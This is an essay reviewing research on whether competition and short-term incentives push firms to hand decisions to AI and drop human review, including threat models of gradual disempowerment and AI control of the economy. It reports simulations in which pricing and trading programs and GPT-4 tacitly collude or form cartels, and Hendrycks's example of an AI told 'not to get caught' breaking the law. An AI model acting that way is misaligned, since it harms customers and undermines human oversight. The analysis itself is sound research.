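Some researchers think competition could eventually transfer control of the whole economy to AI. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which managers use software to make more profitable decisions, then find that it can do nearly all of their work, including settling staff disputes. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The most automated ones trade increasingly with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Goods become cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show a court or a regulator that the companies are doing harm. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people, and the companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive.

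Critch tells the story in three versions. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules loosen them or lose influence. All three end the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives each of them. Critch concludes that correcting one AI system or one company would not be enough, and calls for ways to reduce that pressure. But Critch acknowledges that companies have sometimes competed to raise standards, and that competition is likely to work differently in different industries.

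A fully automated company could still serve its shareholders, who need food and clean air like everyone else, and Critch doesn't explain in detail why it would stop. Competition could be one reason. A board might review its AI's decisions every week, find that rivals without reviews move faster, and cut back to once a year. The board would then know little about what the company was doing, even if its AI had followed every instruction. This would happen only where reviews slowed the company enough to matter.

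In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) makes a more general argument from evolution. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents could meet all three conditions, because companies will adapt them in different ways, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI not to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to do better and spread.

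In Hendrycks's account, companies give up control gradually. They check the AI's work carefully at first, but stop after months without a correction. A company might start by giving its AI detailed instructions for advertisements, then, after a year of good results, just ask it for a new campaign. Later, the company might give the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Hendrycks expects competitors to overtake companies that resist.

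Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but are much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the companies using AI will accept more failures, since a system can be hard to understand and still make fewer mistakes. The evolutionary argument also depends on what the market rewards. If courts and customers punish lawbreaking heavily enough, law-abiding AI will spread instead.

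*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy without any AI seeking power. The economy serves people fairly well today partly because it needs them. Consumers account for about 70% of US spending, and about 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century. If AI did the work, that income would disappear unless governments redistributed wealth on an unprecedented scale, and people would lose much of their influence as buyers and workers.

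Kulveit and colleagues expect four incentives to drive this change:

- Firms that keep strict human oversight will be at a serious disadvantage, because AI will decide better and faster about investments, supplies and the use of resources.
- Firms can copy an AI system at the cost of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train.
- Employers pay payroll taxes and must follow labour laws for people, but face few equivalent costs for AI.
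- Firms and workers will invest less in human skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely.

The point about oversight matters most for delegation, because the other three explain why firms would use AI but not why they would let it decide. It is a prediction, and Kulveit and colleagues do not measure what human oversight costs a firm. Bohnsack and de Wet similarly predict "synthetic competition", in which AI-led companies respond to each other at machine speed. As a sign of the change, they cite Shopify, whose chief executive told staff in 2025 to ask whether AI could do a job before hiring anyone. Under that rule, AI replaces workers, but managers keep the authority to decide.

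*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models Hendrycks's account of fading oversight mathematically, though for individuals and not firms. Relying on AI makes people more productive now but erodes their ability to reason without it. They estimate the risk of an AI failure from how often they have seen one, so every quiet period lowers their estimate and they rely on AI more. If their estimate starts at 30% and falls by a tenth of its value each period, it is about 10% after ten quiet periods. Meanwhile, the true risk grows because more people depend on the same AI systems and fewer can catch their errors. Meng notes, however, that people who fully understood this process would not necessarily lower their estimates.

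Meng finds that people adopt more AI than would be best for society, and attributes this partly to an "arms-race externality", in which anyone whose output falls below the average is penalized and so everyone has a reason to keep up. But in Meng's solution everyone's output equals the average, and people choose the same amount of AI as they would without the penalty. Meng's measure of what is best for society also leaves the penalty out. The excess adoption therefore comes from the model's other two externalities, shared failures and the loss of people able to check AI. This result is a reason to expect too much reliance on AI, but it only weakly supports the claim that competition is the cause.

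### Reasons why firms might hold back

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it calls normal technologies even though they transformed the economy. Narayanan's slides for the paper separate four stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, early adoption, and adaptation by people and organisations. For example, a language model is an invention, while a code editor built on it is a product. The gap between the two is large, and tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful. According to an account of this theory published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, the speed of adoption depends on how fast people can change their behaviour and organisations can find new business models.

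Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) take a similar position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, companies will probably let AI execute trades long before they let it choose which markets to enter.

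*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) examines two scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and questions their shared premise that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence.

Slow organisational change would delay the handover of decisions that Critch describes, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent it. New companies can also avoid this delay by building around AI from the start. But a slow transition gives courts, insurers and customers time to learn which uses of AI fail, and this could change firms' incentives to delegate.

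The cost of oversight matters more than the speed of change, because firms can use AI and still keep human approval. In the cost example, suppose that AI with human approval lowers the unit cost to 27.5, compared with 27 without approval, and that approval prevents the failures. A firm would then gain only about 7 a year by dropping approval, whether or not its rival had dropped it, so no firm would accept an expected loss of 30 to do so.

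The claim that competition removes human oversight is much more convincing for trading and pricing than for corporate strategy. When a firm must make thousands of decisions a minute, waiting for a person to approve them would cancel most of the benefit of delegating them to AI. But a board that takes a week to review an acquisition loses little if the deal takes six months anyway.

Customers can also make caution profitable. Suppose they would pay 2 less per unit (5% of the original price) to a supplier that lets AI decide alone. In the cost example, a firm would then earn more by not delegating, whether or not its rival delegated. But customers can reward caution only if they know about it. A hospital can ask a medical equipment supplier how it makes decisions, but someone buying a kettle online probably never will.

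Insurers could do some of this work for customers. If each firm's failures cost outsiders an expected 15 a year, two firms that delegated would make society as a whole worse off. An insurer that covered all the losses would charge each firm 45, which is the 30 it bears itself plus the 15 borne by outsiders, and neither would delegate. But insurers, like firms, have to estimate the chance of rare disasters from short records. If they underestimate it, they will charge too little and encourage firms to delegate.

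Competition doesn't force a company to ship everything it builds. OpenAI's market is very competitive, but Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the planned October 2026 release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI behaves as its developers intend. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (November 2026) said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. But it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short. The decision was also about selling an AI model, and a company that would not sell an unreliable model might still let a reliable one run its finances.

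### How to tell which view is right

Both sides expect companies to use more AI, so rising adoption cannot settle their disagreement about why companies stop requiring human approval of AI decisions. If competition is the reason, we would expect a company to drop approval soon after a close rival does, even if its own AI has not become more accurate. We would also expect companies that keep approval to lose sales or profit. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, we would expect a company to drop approval once it has reorganised its work and built up a good record with the AI, whatever its rivals do.

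Companies might stop requiring human approval for AI decisions in the same month without having influenced each other, because a better AI model reaches all of them at once. Timing alone is therefore not enough to show that competition pushes firms to delegate. A good test would need cases where a company's rival began delegating for reasons unrelated to that company's own situation.

Hotels could provide a test of whether competition pushes firms to delegate. Suppose a national chain orders all its hotels to let AI set room prices without human approval. Researchers could compare independent hotels near one of the chain's branches with similar hotels elsewhere. They would need to know when each hotel stopped requiring approval, how often its AI was making mistakes at the time, and how its profits changed over the next two years. If the hotels near the chain dropped approval sooner, even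 though their AI was no more accurate, and those that kept requiring approval lost money, competition would be the likely cause. If both groups dropped approval at the same pace, or the hotels that kept it did just as well, the case that competition drives delegation would be much weaker.

Hotels' responses to a public failure would also help show whether customers, lenders and insurers have real influence. Suppose one hotel's AI sells a month of rooms for almost nothing. If these groups do have influence, nearby hotels should bring back human approval, at least for large price changes. In Meng's model, however, people under strong pressure to maintain output respond to AI failures by using more AI. A hotel under such pressure might add a second AI to check the first and continue without human approval.

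## Short-term profit and managers' incentives

A manager may hand a decision to AI too early, even if no rival has done so, because the savings come at once and the losses may come after the manager has left. Short-termism means giving up long-run value to improve the results a company will soon report. Cutting human review of an AI's decisions could be an example, since the saved wages raise this year's profit while a rare failure may be years away.

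### Stein's model of inflated earnings

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows why a manager who wants a high share price can still have an incentive to inflate profit even when investors can see through it.

In the model, a company's profit has a lasting part, which changes slowly, and a temporary part, which is luck. Investors see only the total and use it to estimate the lasting part. The manager can secretly add an amount b to this year's profit, for example by spending less on looking after clients, but this lowers next year's profit by c(b). The first dollar brought forward costs 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the yearly return investors require, so it does the company no harm, but each further dollar costs more.

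The manager will sell a fraction s of their shares at this year's price. Investors give the latest profit a weight of w when they estimate the lasting part. An extra dollar of profit therefore raises their forecast for every future year by w dollars, and raises the company's market value by w/r. The manager keeps bringing profit forward until

c′(b) = (1 + r) / (1 − s) × (1 + s × w / r)

where c′(b) is next year's cost of the last dollar brought forward.

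Suppose r is 10%, w is 30% and s is 20%. An extra dollar of profit then adds $3 to the company's market value, and the manager stops only when the last dollar costs the company $2.20 next year. At that point the manager's gain, which is the dollar itself plus 20% of $3, equals the loss, which is 80% of $2.20 discounted for a year at 10%. Both are $1.60. A manager who planned to sell no shares would stop when the last dollar cost the company $1.10 next year, before doing any harm.

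Investors expect managers to inflate profit and subtract the expected amount from the profit they see, so the share price is right on average. The inflation still loses the company money every year, but a manager who stops alone lowers the share price. If investors expect $10 million of inflation and the manager adds none, profit comes in $10 million below their forecast. They conclude that the business has got worse, and its market value falls by $30 million. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma between managers and the stock market.

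Stein notes that a manager who isn't planning to sell faces the same pressure if a takeover might force a sale, if the company will have to issue new shares, or if the manager's pay depends on the share price.

The model applies only to spending that investors can't observe. They can see a new factory, but they can't separate an investment in customer loyalty from ordinary running costs. Human review of AI decisions fits this description well. Reviewers' wages are a running cost, and even if a company published how many reviewers it has, investors couldn't tell whether those reviewers read the AI's proposals or just clicked "approve". Stein's model also suggests that the pressure is greatest at mature companies, because their current profit is a good guide to their future profit. Investors give little weight to this year's profit at a start-up that hasn't finished its first product.

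### A manager with three years left

Suppose a company pays $2 million a year for people to check its AI's decisions. Without them, there would be a 4% chance each year of a failure costing $60 million. That is an expected loss of $2.4 million a year, more than the reviewers cost, so the company should keep them.

The manager who decides will leave in three years. They earn $500,000 a year plus a bonus of 5% of any savings, so dropping the reviewers would earn them an extra $100,000 a year. If the AI fails, they lose that year's bonus, and they lose their job at the end of the year.

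| When the AI first fails | Chance | Manager's total bonus | Salary the manager loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not within three years | 88.5% | $300,000 | $0 |
| First year | 4.0% | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Second year | 3.8% | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Third year | 3.7% | $200,000 | $0 |

On average, a manager who drops the reviewers gains about $277,000 in bonuses and loses about $59,000 in salary. The company loses an average of $400,000 a year. If failures took four years to discover, as they might at an insurer whose AI underpriced long-term policies, the manager would collect the full $300,000 without any risk.

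The share price could make this worse. With the same r and w as before, $2 million of unexpected profit would immediately raise the company's market value by $6 million. Its true value would fall by $4 million, the present value of a loss of $400,000 a year at a 10% discount rate. Investors who expected such cuts would mark down every company for the hidden risk. A company that kept its reviewers would then suffer the same markdown and also report a lower profit.

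A manager who also had to bear 5% of any loss would be $20,000 a year worse off on average without the reviewers, and so would keep them. But 5% of a $60 million loss is $3 million, which few managers on this salary could pay.

Fear of dismissal can also make managers too cautious. If the yearly chance of failure were 3%, the company would gain by dropping the reviewers, but a manager with a $4 million salary would keep them because losing the job would cost too much. Short tenure therefore leads to early delegation mainly when the manager has little to lose from a failure. Replacing the manager with an AI might not help, since the language model GPT-4o also focused on the short term in a management game.

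### Evidence for and against short-termism

Many executives say they would give up long-run value to meet a short-term target. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and conducted 20 interviews. If their company was about to miss an earnings target, 80% would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if it sacrificed a little value. Only 8% would change their accounting assumptions. The survey also found that 78% would give up some value for smoother earnings.

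Executives in the survey also considered a project with a 16% return at a company whose cost of capital was 12%. On average, they put the chance that the company would take on the project at 80% if it could still match analysts' forecasts, and at 59% if the project would make it miss the forecast by 10 cents a share.

Human review, like maintenance, costs money now to prevent trouble later. One executive told Graham and colleagues that auditors can second-guess a company's accounting but can't readily challenge ordinary business decisions. Auditors would probably find it just as hard to object to a cut in reviewers.

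Only about 10% of the executives approached took part, and what people say about a hypothetical case may differ from what they do. Graham and colleagues suspect that the true figures are higher, since executives have little reason to admit to destroying value. Many of the executives saw destroying value as the lesser evil, because missing a target can sharply lower the share price.

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. Their data on private companies covered more than 400,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011. They assumed that private companies face less short-term pressure because their owners often run them or watch the managers closely. Private companies invested substantially more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly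 to changes in investment opportunities.

Listed companies might invest less for other reasons, such as managers who prefer to avoid effort and difficult decisions. Asker and colleagues therefore checked whether the gap between listed and private companies depended on how strongly share prices in an industry react to earnings news. In industries where prices did not react, listed and private companies responded equally to new opportunities. The gap was larger in industries where prices reacted more, because listed companies were less responsive there while private ones were just as responsive. Stein's model predicts this pattern, because managers gain nothing from inflating earnings that investors ignore.

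*Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used a representative sample of US corporate tax returns. It found that listed and private companies invested similar amounts in physical capital, but that listed companies spent roughly 50% more on research and development, relative to their assets, than similar private ones. This is evidence against the idea that the stock market makes companies neglect the future.

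Listed companies might still spend their research money on safer ideas. Gao, Hsu and Li (2018), in *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms*, found that listed companies' patents relied more on existing knowledge than private firms' patents did, and were less likely to be in new areas of technology. They identified investors' shorter horizons as a key reason. The UK government's *The impact of listing on business investment* found no consensus among the few studies of short-termism and investment.

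Kaplan (2017), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, makes the broadest case against the claim that companies are too focused on the short term. Critics have accused American companies of neglecting the long run since about 1980. If they were right, profits should have fallen, but corporate profits were near a post-war high as a share of the economy. Venture capital funds, which can wait ten years for a return, should also have earned unusually high returns from the projects that listed companies passed up. They did very well in the 1990s, but Kaplan finds that their returns have not been unusually high since the early 2000s.

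Kaplan also points to share prices. Investors who expected companies to grow slowly would pay less for each dollar of earnings, but a standard measure of price relative to long-run earnings stood at 28.7, against a historical median of 16.1. Lower interest rates could explain much of this difference. Kaplan estimates that rates may have fallen by about 3 percentage points since the early 1980s, roughly enough to account for the higher prices. However, Kaplan notes that prices have historically tended to be lower relative to earnings when interest rates were unusually low.

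This is good evidence against the claim that short-termism has ruined American business, but much weaker evidence about rare failures. Without its reviewers, the company in the example above would report a higher profit in 24 years out of 25. Thousands of companies could take such risks while total profits and share prices looked healthy, especially if the failures had not yet happened or if they harmed outsiders instead of the companies.

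### Traders' bonuses

A bonus that rewards gains but doesn't penalize losses encourages a trader to choose a system that usually makes money but occasionally loses a very large amount. Suppose a trader can use either of two AI systems. The steady one earns $10 million every year. The risky one earns $15 million in 95% of years and loses $150 million in the other 5%. The trader gets 10% of any profit and nothing in a losing year.

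| Yearly average | Steady system | Risky system |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit before bonuses | $10,000,000 | $6,750,000 |
| Trader's bonus, paid at once | $1,000,000 | $1,425,000 |
| Trader's bonus, held for three years | $1,000,000 | $1,222,000 |
| Trader's bonus, held for seven years | $1,000,000 | $995,000 |

The steady system is better for the firm, but the trader earns more with the risky one. In the last two rows, the firm holds back each bonus and cancels it if the system has a losing year before it is paid. Holding bonuses for three years is not enough to change the trader's choice. The firm would have to hold them for seven years, although a shorter delay might be enough for a trader who expected to be out of work after a crash.

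The trader might also choose the risky system in good faith. It has a 60% chance of going ten years without a loss, so a ten-year test would probably show it earning 50% more than the steady one, with no sign of danger. Holding back bonuses gives the trader a reason to look for hidden risks but no way to find them. This is one reason to have the risk officer choose the tests instead of the trader.

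### Pressure on chief executives to show results from AI

Some chief executives say that their own jobs depend on AI. Dataiku's press release *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) reports in its text that 80% of them feel at risk, but gives the figure as 78% in its headline. It also gives the share whose boards are pressing for measurable results as 62% in one place and 67% in another. Harris Poll ran the survey online in February and March 2026 for Dataiku, which sells AI software. The survey covered 900 chief executives in eight countries, all at companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

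The press release says chief executives' jobs are at risk "if AI fails". A summary, Dataiku's *Beyond Adoption* (2026), says they are at risk if the company does not deliver measurable business gains from AI by the end of 2026. The difference matters because a chief executive who fears an AI disaster has a reason to keep human approval, while one who fears a lack of results has a reason to drop it.

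Dataiku presents the 80% as a rise from 74% a year earlier. But the *Global AI Confessions Report* (2025) covered only the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and the 2026 survey added four countries in Asia and the Middle East. Among American chief executives, the share rose only from 79% (Fortune, 2025) to 81%.

Answers also seem to depend heavily on how the question is worded. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) asked 640 chief executives whether their job stability depended on "getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026", and half said it did. Yet only 6% of the 2,360 executives BCG asked said their organisation would pull back if its AI investments did not produce the desired financial impact within 12 months. This suggests companies are more patient than the talk of executives losing their jobs implies, although BCG, like Dataiku, has a commercial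 interest in companies spending on AI.

A company under pressure to show results from AI can report savings from systems that draft contracts or answer customers while people still make the final decisions. In the 2026 Dataiku survey, 51% of chief executives still required human approval for business-critical decisions, and 65% worried more about investing too much in AI than too little.

Studies that directly test whether pressure from investors leads companies to adopt AI or cut oversight are hard to find. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that adoption among large US companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. Technology companies with more advanced adoption tend to have a higher market value relative to their assets. Investors may be rewarding adoption, or highly valued companies may simply have more money to spend on AI.

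*Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) links a focus on short-term share price gains to undue risk-taking, and raises the concern that AI tools could make investors more short-sighted by letting them analyse market data in real time. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that companies favour replacing staff with AI because the gains are immediate and easy to count, and because the promise of automation supports their valuation. It also notes that regulators have begun to act against "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI. Investor pressure may therefore lead some companies to claim to have delegated more to AI than they have.

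## Markets in which every rival has delegated

Once every firm in a market has delegated its decisions to AI, prices and profits depend on how the AI systems respond to each other. Competition between them could push profits down, or they could settle on high prices that nobody agreed on. The evidence comes mostly from mathematical models and simulations, because AI agents that set prices or strategy are too new to have much of a record. In many of these studies, profits stay well above the competitive level. If that happened in practice, firms would have another reason to delegate, and their customers would bear the cost.

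### Settling on a strategy too early

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a 2026 article in the journal Strategy Science, models a market in which every firm lets its own AI choose its business model. Each AI has a catalogue of business models, which may contain trillions, and a way to forecast what each would earn. In every period, it picks the business model with the best forecast and updates its forecasts based on the result, without any information on what the other business models would have earned.

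The paper proves that such a market eventually comes very close to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each firm's choice is best according to its own forecasts and nothing the firm experiences contradicts those forecasts. A better option may still exist, because a forecast about something the firm never tries can stay wrong forever.

In the paper's example, two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each AI can make 22.5 units (half of what a monopolist would make), 30 units (what each of two competing firms would normally make) or 45 units (which would push the price down to cost if both chose it). In 10% of periods, the price randomly changes to one of the other five possible prices. The table shows the AIs' forecasts and what each option would actually earn.

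| Output | Profit forecast at the start | Forecast after many periods | True average profit if the rival makes 22.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 837 | 959 | 959 |
| 30 | 778 | 778 | 1,080 |
| 45 | 534 | 534 | 1,026 |

Both AIs begin with 22.5 units because that quantity has the highest forecast. Results exceed the forecast, so it rises and neither AI tries another quantity. Yet an AI that switched to 30 units would earn about 1,080 instead of 959. Its rival would not respond, because the rival's forecast for 22.5 units would fall only to about 810, which is still above 778. Customers usually pay 55 instead of 40, although neither AI is trying to keep the price up.

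The high price in this example comes from the AIs' starting forecasts. If both had initially favoured 30 units, they would have stayed there and earned about 882 each. The theorem therefore predicts that firms will stop trying new strategies, but not that their profits will be high.

An outsider might not notice that a firm had stopped experimenting. A company whose business model is to launch new products every year would keep launching them but never test a different way of doing business. The AIs in the model experiment as long as they expect it to be profitable, but their forecasts may be wrong. A firm could instead tell its AI to try a random option now and then. This is cheap for a shop that tests a new price for an hour, but very expensive for a retailer that would have to open stores in another country.

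### Why managers would leave a profitable AI alone

A manager in the model can restart the learning process by adding a new business model to the AI's catalogue. The paper considers a manager who might search for a cheaper way of operating, and who should do so only if

η × δ^d × (2ω − 1) × s / (1 − δ) > K + η × (1 − δ^d) × V

Here η is the chance that the search succeeds, and s is the yearly saving if it does. The market then takes d years to settle again, and ω is the chance that it returns to high profits instead of fierce competition. K is the cost of the search and the disruption, V is the present value of the firm's profits if nothing changes, and δ is the value today of a dollar next year.

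Suppose the search costs $5 million and has a 50% chance of finding a saving of $10 million a year. The market would take two years to settle, with an 80% chance of returning to high profits, and δ is 0.9. The left-hand side is then $24.3 million. If V is $100 million, the right-hand side is $14.5 million and the manager should search. If V is $300 million, the right-hand side is $33.5 million and the manager should leave the AI alone, because a more profitable firm has more to lose.

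This result depends on the strong assumption that the firm earns nothing in the years when the market is settling down. V matters in the formula only because of that assumption, and a real firm would probably keep much of its profit in those years. The paper also gives a better reason for caution, which is that fierce competition could eliminate the firm's profits. But in that case the formula subtracts only an amount equal to the saving, so it understates how much a very profitable firm would lose.

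The paper also assumes that people can sense when their list of options is incomplete and that current AI can't. It supports this partly with a 2023 finding that AI did much worse than people on a set of abstract puzzles. That evidence is out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a later and harder version of the test, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. But even if AI can think of new business models, a manager with high profits may not want to try them.

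### How pricing programs learn to punish price cuts

Tacit collusion means that rivals keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. High prices alone don't prove it, so economists also look for a system of rewards and punishments, in which a firm that cuts its price gains at first but loses more when its rivals respond.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple pricing programs could learn such a system by themselves. Two programs sold similar products in a simulated market, and each chose one of 15 prices in every period. They had both prices from the previous period, but they had no information about demand and could not communicate.

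Each program used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of scores for every possible action in every situation. Here a situation is a pair of previous prices, so there are 225 situations, 15 possible prices in each and 3,375 scores in all. After each period, the program updates one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + δ × best score in the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ is the weight on future profit. Because the formula includes the next situation, a price that earns a lot now can still score low if it leads to poor profits later. The programs start by choosing at random and gradually come to rely on their scores.

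Punishment can emerge roughly as follows. One program happens to cut its price, and its rival loses sales. The rival earns more in this situation by lowering its own price, so it learns to respond to price cuts with cuts of its own. The first program's cuts then lead to several periods of poor profit, so it learns to give price cuts a lower score. The details differ from run to run because each pair of programs has its own history of experiments.

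Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% (full competition) to 100% (what a monopolist would earn). Across a wide range of learning settings, the programs scored 70–90%. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both programs had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program responded by dropping its price to about 1.54. In most cases, prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

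Two further tests support the view that punishment kept prices high. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish rivals, and earned only slightly more than competitive profits. The same was true of programs that gave little weight to the future, for which later punishment hardly mattered.

The programs still earned substantial extra profits in more complicated markets. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four, compared with 85% for two firms at the same settings. It was 71% when one of two firms had costs a quarter of the other's. The biggest obstacle was a rival that entered and left the market at random, which brought the figure below 60%.

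### How faster repricing raises prices without collusion

Automated pricing can raise prices even if no program punishes rivals for cutting theirs. The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) that this can happen when one firm changes its prices more often than another.

Suppose two online shops have no costs, and each sells 60 units, minus 3 for every dollar of its own price, plus 2 for every dollar of its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, both charge $15. Now suppose one shop sets its price once a week, while the other has a program that finds its most profitable response within the hour.

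| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | $15.00 | $15.00 | $675 | $675 |
| One shop reprices faster | $17.14 | $15.71 | $686 | $741 |

The slow shop charges more because it has less to gain from a low price. If it cut its price, the fast shop would soon follow and win back many customers. The fast shop then raises its own price a little because its rival has become more expensive. Each shop chooses its most profitable price, without threats or an agreement.

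Both shops gain and their customers pay more, whereas in the earlier examples delegation left every firm worse off. The faster shop gains more, so each has a reason to automate first. Brown and MacKay find that prices can also stay high when both firms use programs that react to each other, because each firm knows its rival's program will follow its price.

### Trading programs that hold back

Traders who know something that the market doesn't can also gain by competing less. Suppose two speculators know that a share trading at $100 is worth $110, and that every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 3,300 shares, the price rises to $106.67 and each makes about $11,100. If each holds back and buys 2,500, the price rises only to $105 and each makes $12,500. The price is then $5 below the share's true value instead of $3.33, so anyone who sells at that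 price loses more.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which the informed speculators are programs that learn by trial and error. Without communicating, the programs learned to hold back in their trading and earned profits above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues identify two ways this can happen.

One way trading programs can keep each other from trading too much is punishment. They can't see each other's orders, but they can see the price. If it moves further than it should, they respond as if a rival had traded too much, and all of them trade aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profits. This works only if there is little random trading, so that the price clearly reflects the programs' own trades, and if many investors trade without reacting to information about the share's value.

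The other is a flaw in how the programs learn, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose a program places a large order and loses money because random trading moved the price. It gives large orders a low score and stops placing them, so the score is never corrected. Good luck does less damage, because the program repeats the action and the score soon adjusts to what the action usually earns. Over time, all the programs stop trading aggressively. As in the example with three levels of output, they settle on a choice because they never retest the alternatives. Hadfield and Koh cite research suggesting that forcing such programs to explore more would bring prices closer to the competitive level.

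The trading programs make prices less accurate and can also make the market less liquid, making it harder to trade without moving the price. Over-pruning is harder to prevent than punishment because, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes, it persists even in markets where prices are already accurate. The same survey warns that traders who use the same model may make the same mistakes at the same time, so their errors would no longer cancel out.

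The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion requires agreement or intent. This is a fair criticism of the word "collusion", especially for over-pruning, where no program is deterring another, but the sellers in the example lose the same amount whatever the cause.

### Language models that choose how much to produce

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and their total output determines the price. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had language models run firms in such a market. In each period, a model chose its firm's output and how much to invest in reducing costs. It could see its own past results, the price and total output, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximize profit. Most experiments used GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations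 old.

GPT-4 competed well against simple programs. It found the most profitable response in all three runs against a program that always produced the competitive amount. It reached the competitive outcome in all three runs against a program that always chose the best response to the previous period. But when two copies of GPT-4 faced each other, they produced less than the competitive amount, sometimes only half of it. Across nine runs, average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the competitive level.

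The researchers then gave GPT-4 control of five firms with market shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. The four largest produced less than the competitive amount, which raised prices by 12–32%. The smallest produced more than the competitive amount and earned over twice its competitive profit. Its extra output was too small to lower prices much, so it could benefit from the higher prices without limiting its own output.

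Much of the small firm's gain came from its thin margin. Each unit cost 0.95 to make and sold for 1 at the competitive price, leaving a margin of 0.05. A 12% price rise would more than triple this margin, so the firm could gain without selling more.

The small firm's strategy worked only while the large firms limited their output. When Deshpande and Jacobson put the best-response program in charge of the two largest firms, prices fell almost to the competitive level and the smallest firm no longer produced much more than its competitive amount. They suggest that regulators could control a market by requiring only its largest firms to behave this way. That would be difficult, because a regulator would have to know each firm's costs and demand to tell whether the firm had complied.

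Deshpande and Jacobson argue that GPT-4 was clearly able to optimise, because it chose nearly the best investment almost every time, and that it therefore restricted output deliberately. The investment choices are weak evidence for this, because the best investment was almost always the maximum that the rules permitted, which is easy to find, while the best output depends on what rivals do. Unlike Calvano and colleagues, Deshpande and Jacobson did not force one firm to expand to see whether the others punished it.

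Language models have also divided up markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models each came to specialise in some of the products without communicating. In a simulated vending-machine business, AI agents that could send each other messages formed explicit price cartels.

### How well the results apply to real markets

With typical settings, the programs in Calvano and colleagues' main experiments took about 850,000 periods to learn, which is 19 months for a shop that changes its prices every minute and more than 2,000 years for one that changes them daily. The programs began raising prices much earlier, but few firms would let a program choose prices at random for months.

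Newer methods are much faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a more modern learning program that could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about five weeks at one price a minute. However, the programs learned punishments strong enough to make price cuts unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. Language models hardly need a learning phase, since their training data covers competition and pricing. The copies of GPT-4 in the Cournot experiments reached high prices within 300 periods.

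Simplified markets are a more serious problem. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, noted that some results with Q-learning disappeared when random noise was added, and that better learning algorithms might collude less. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, support this for conventional programs. They simulated a market in which two firms sell identical products and the cheaper one gets every customer. Of the 28 possible pairings of seven learning methods, 25 ended up close to the competitive price, though some took millions of periods.

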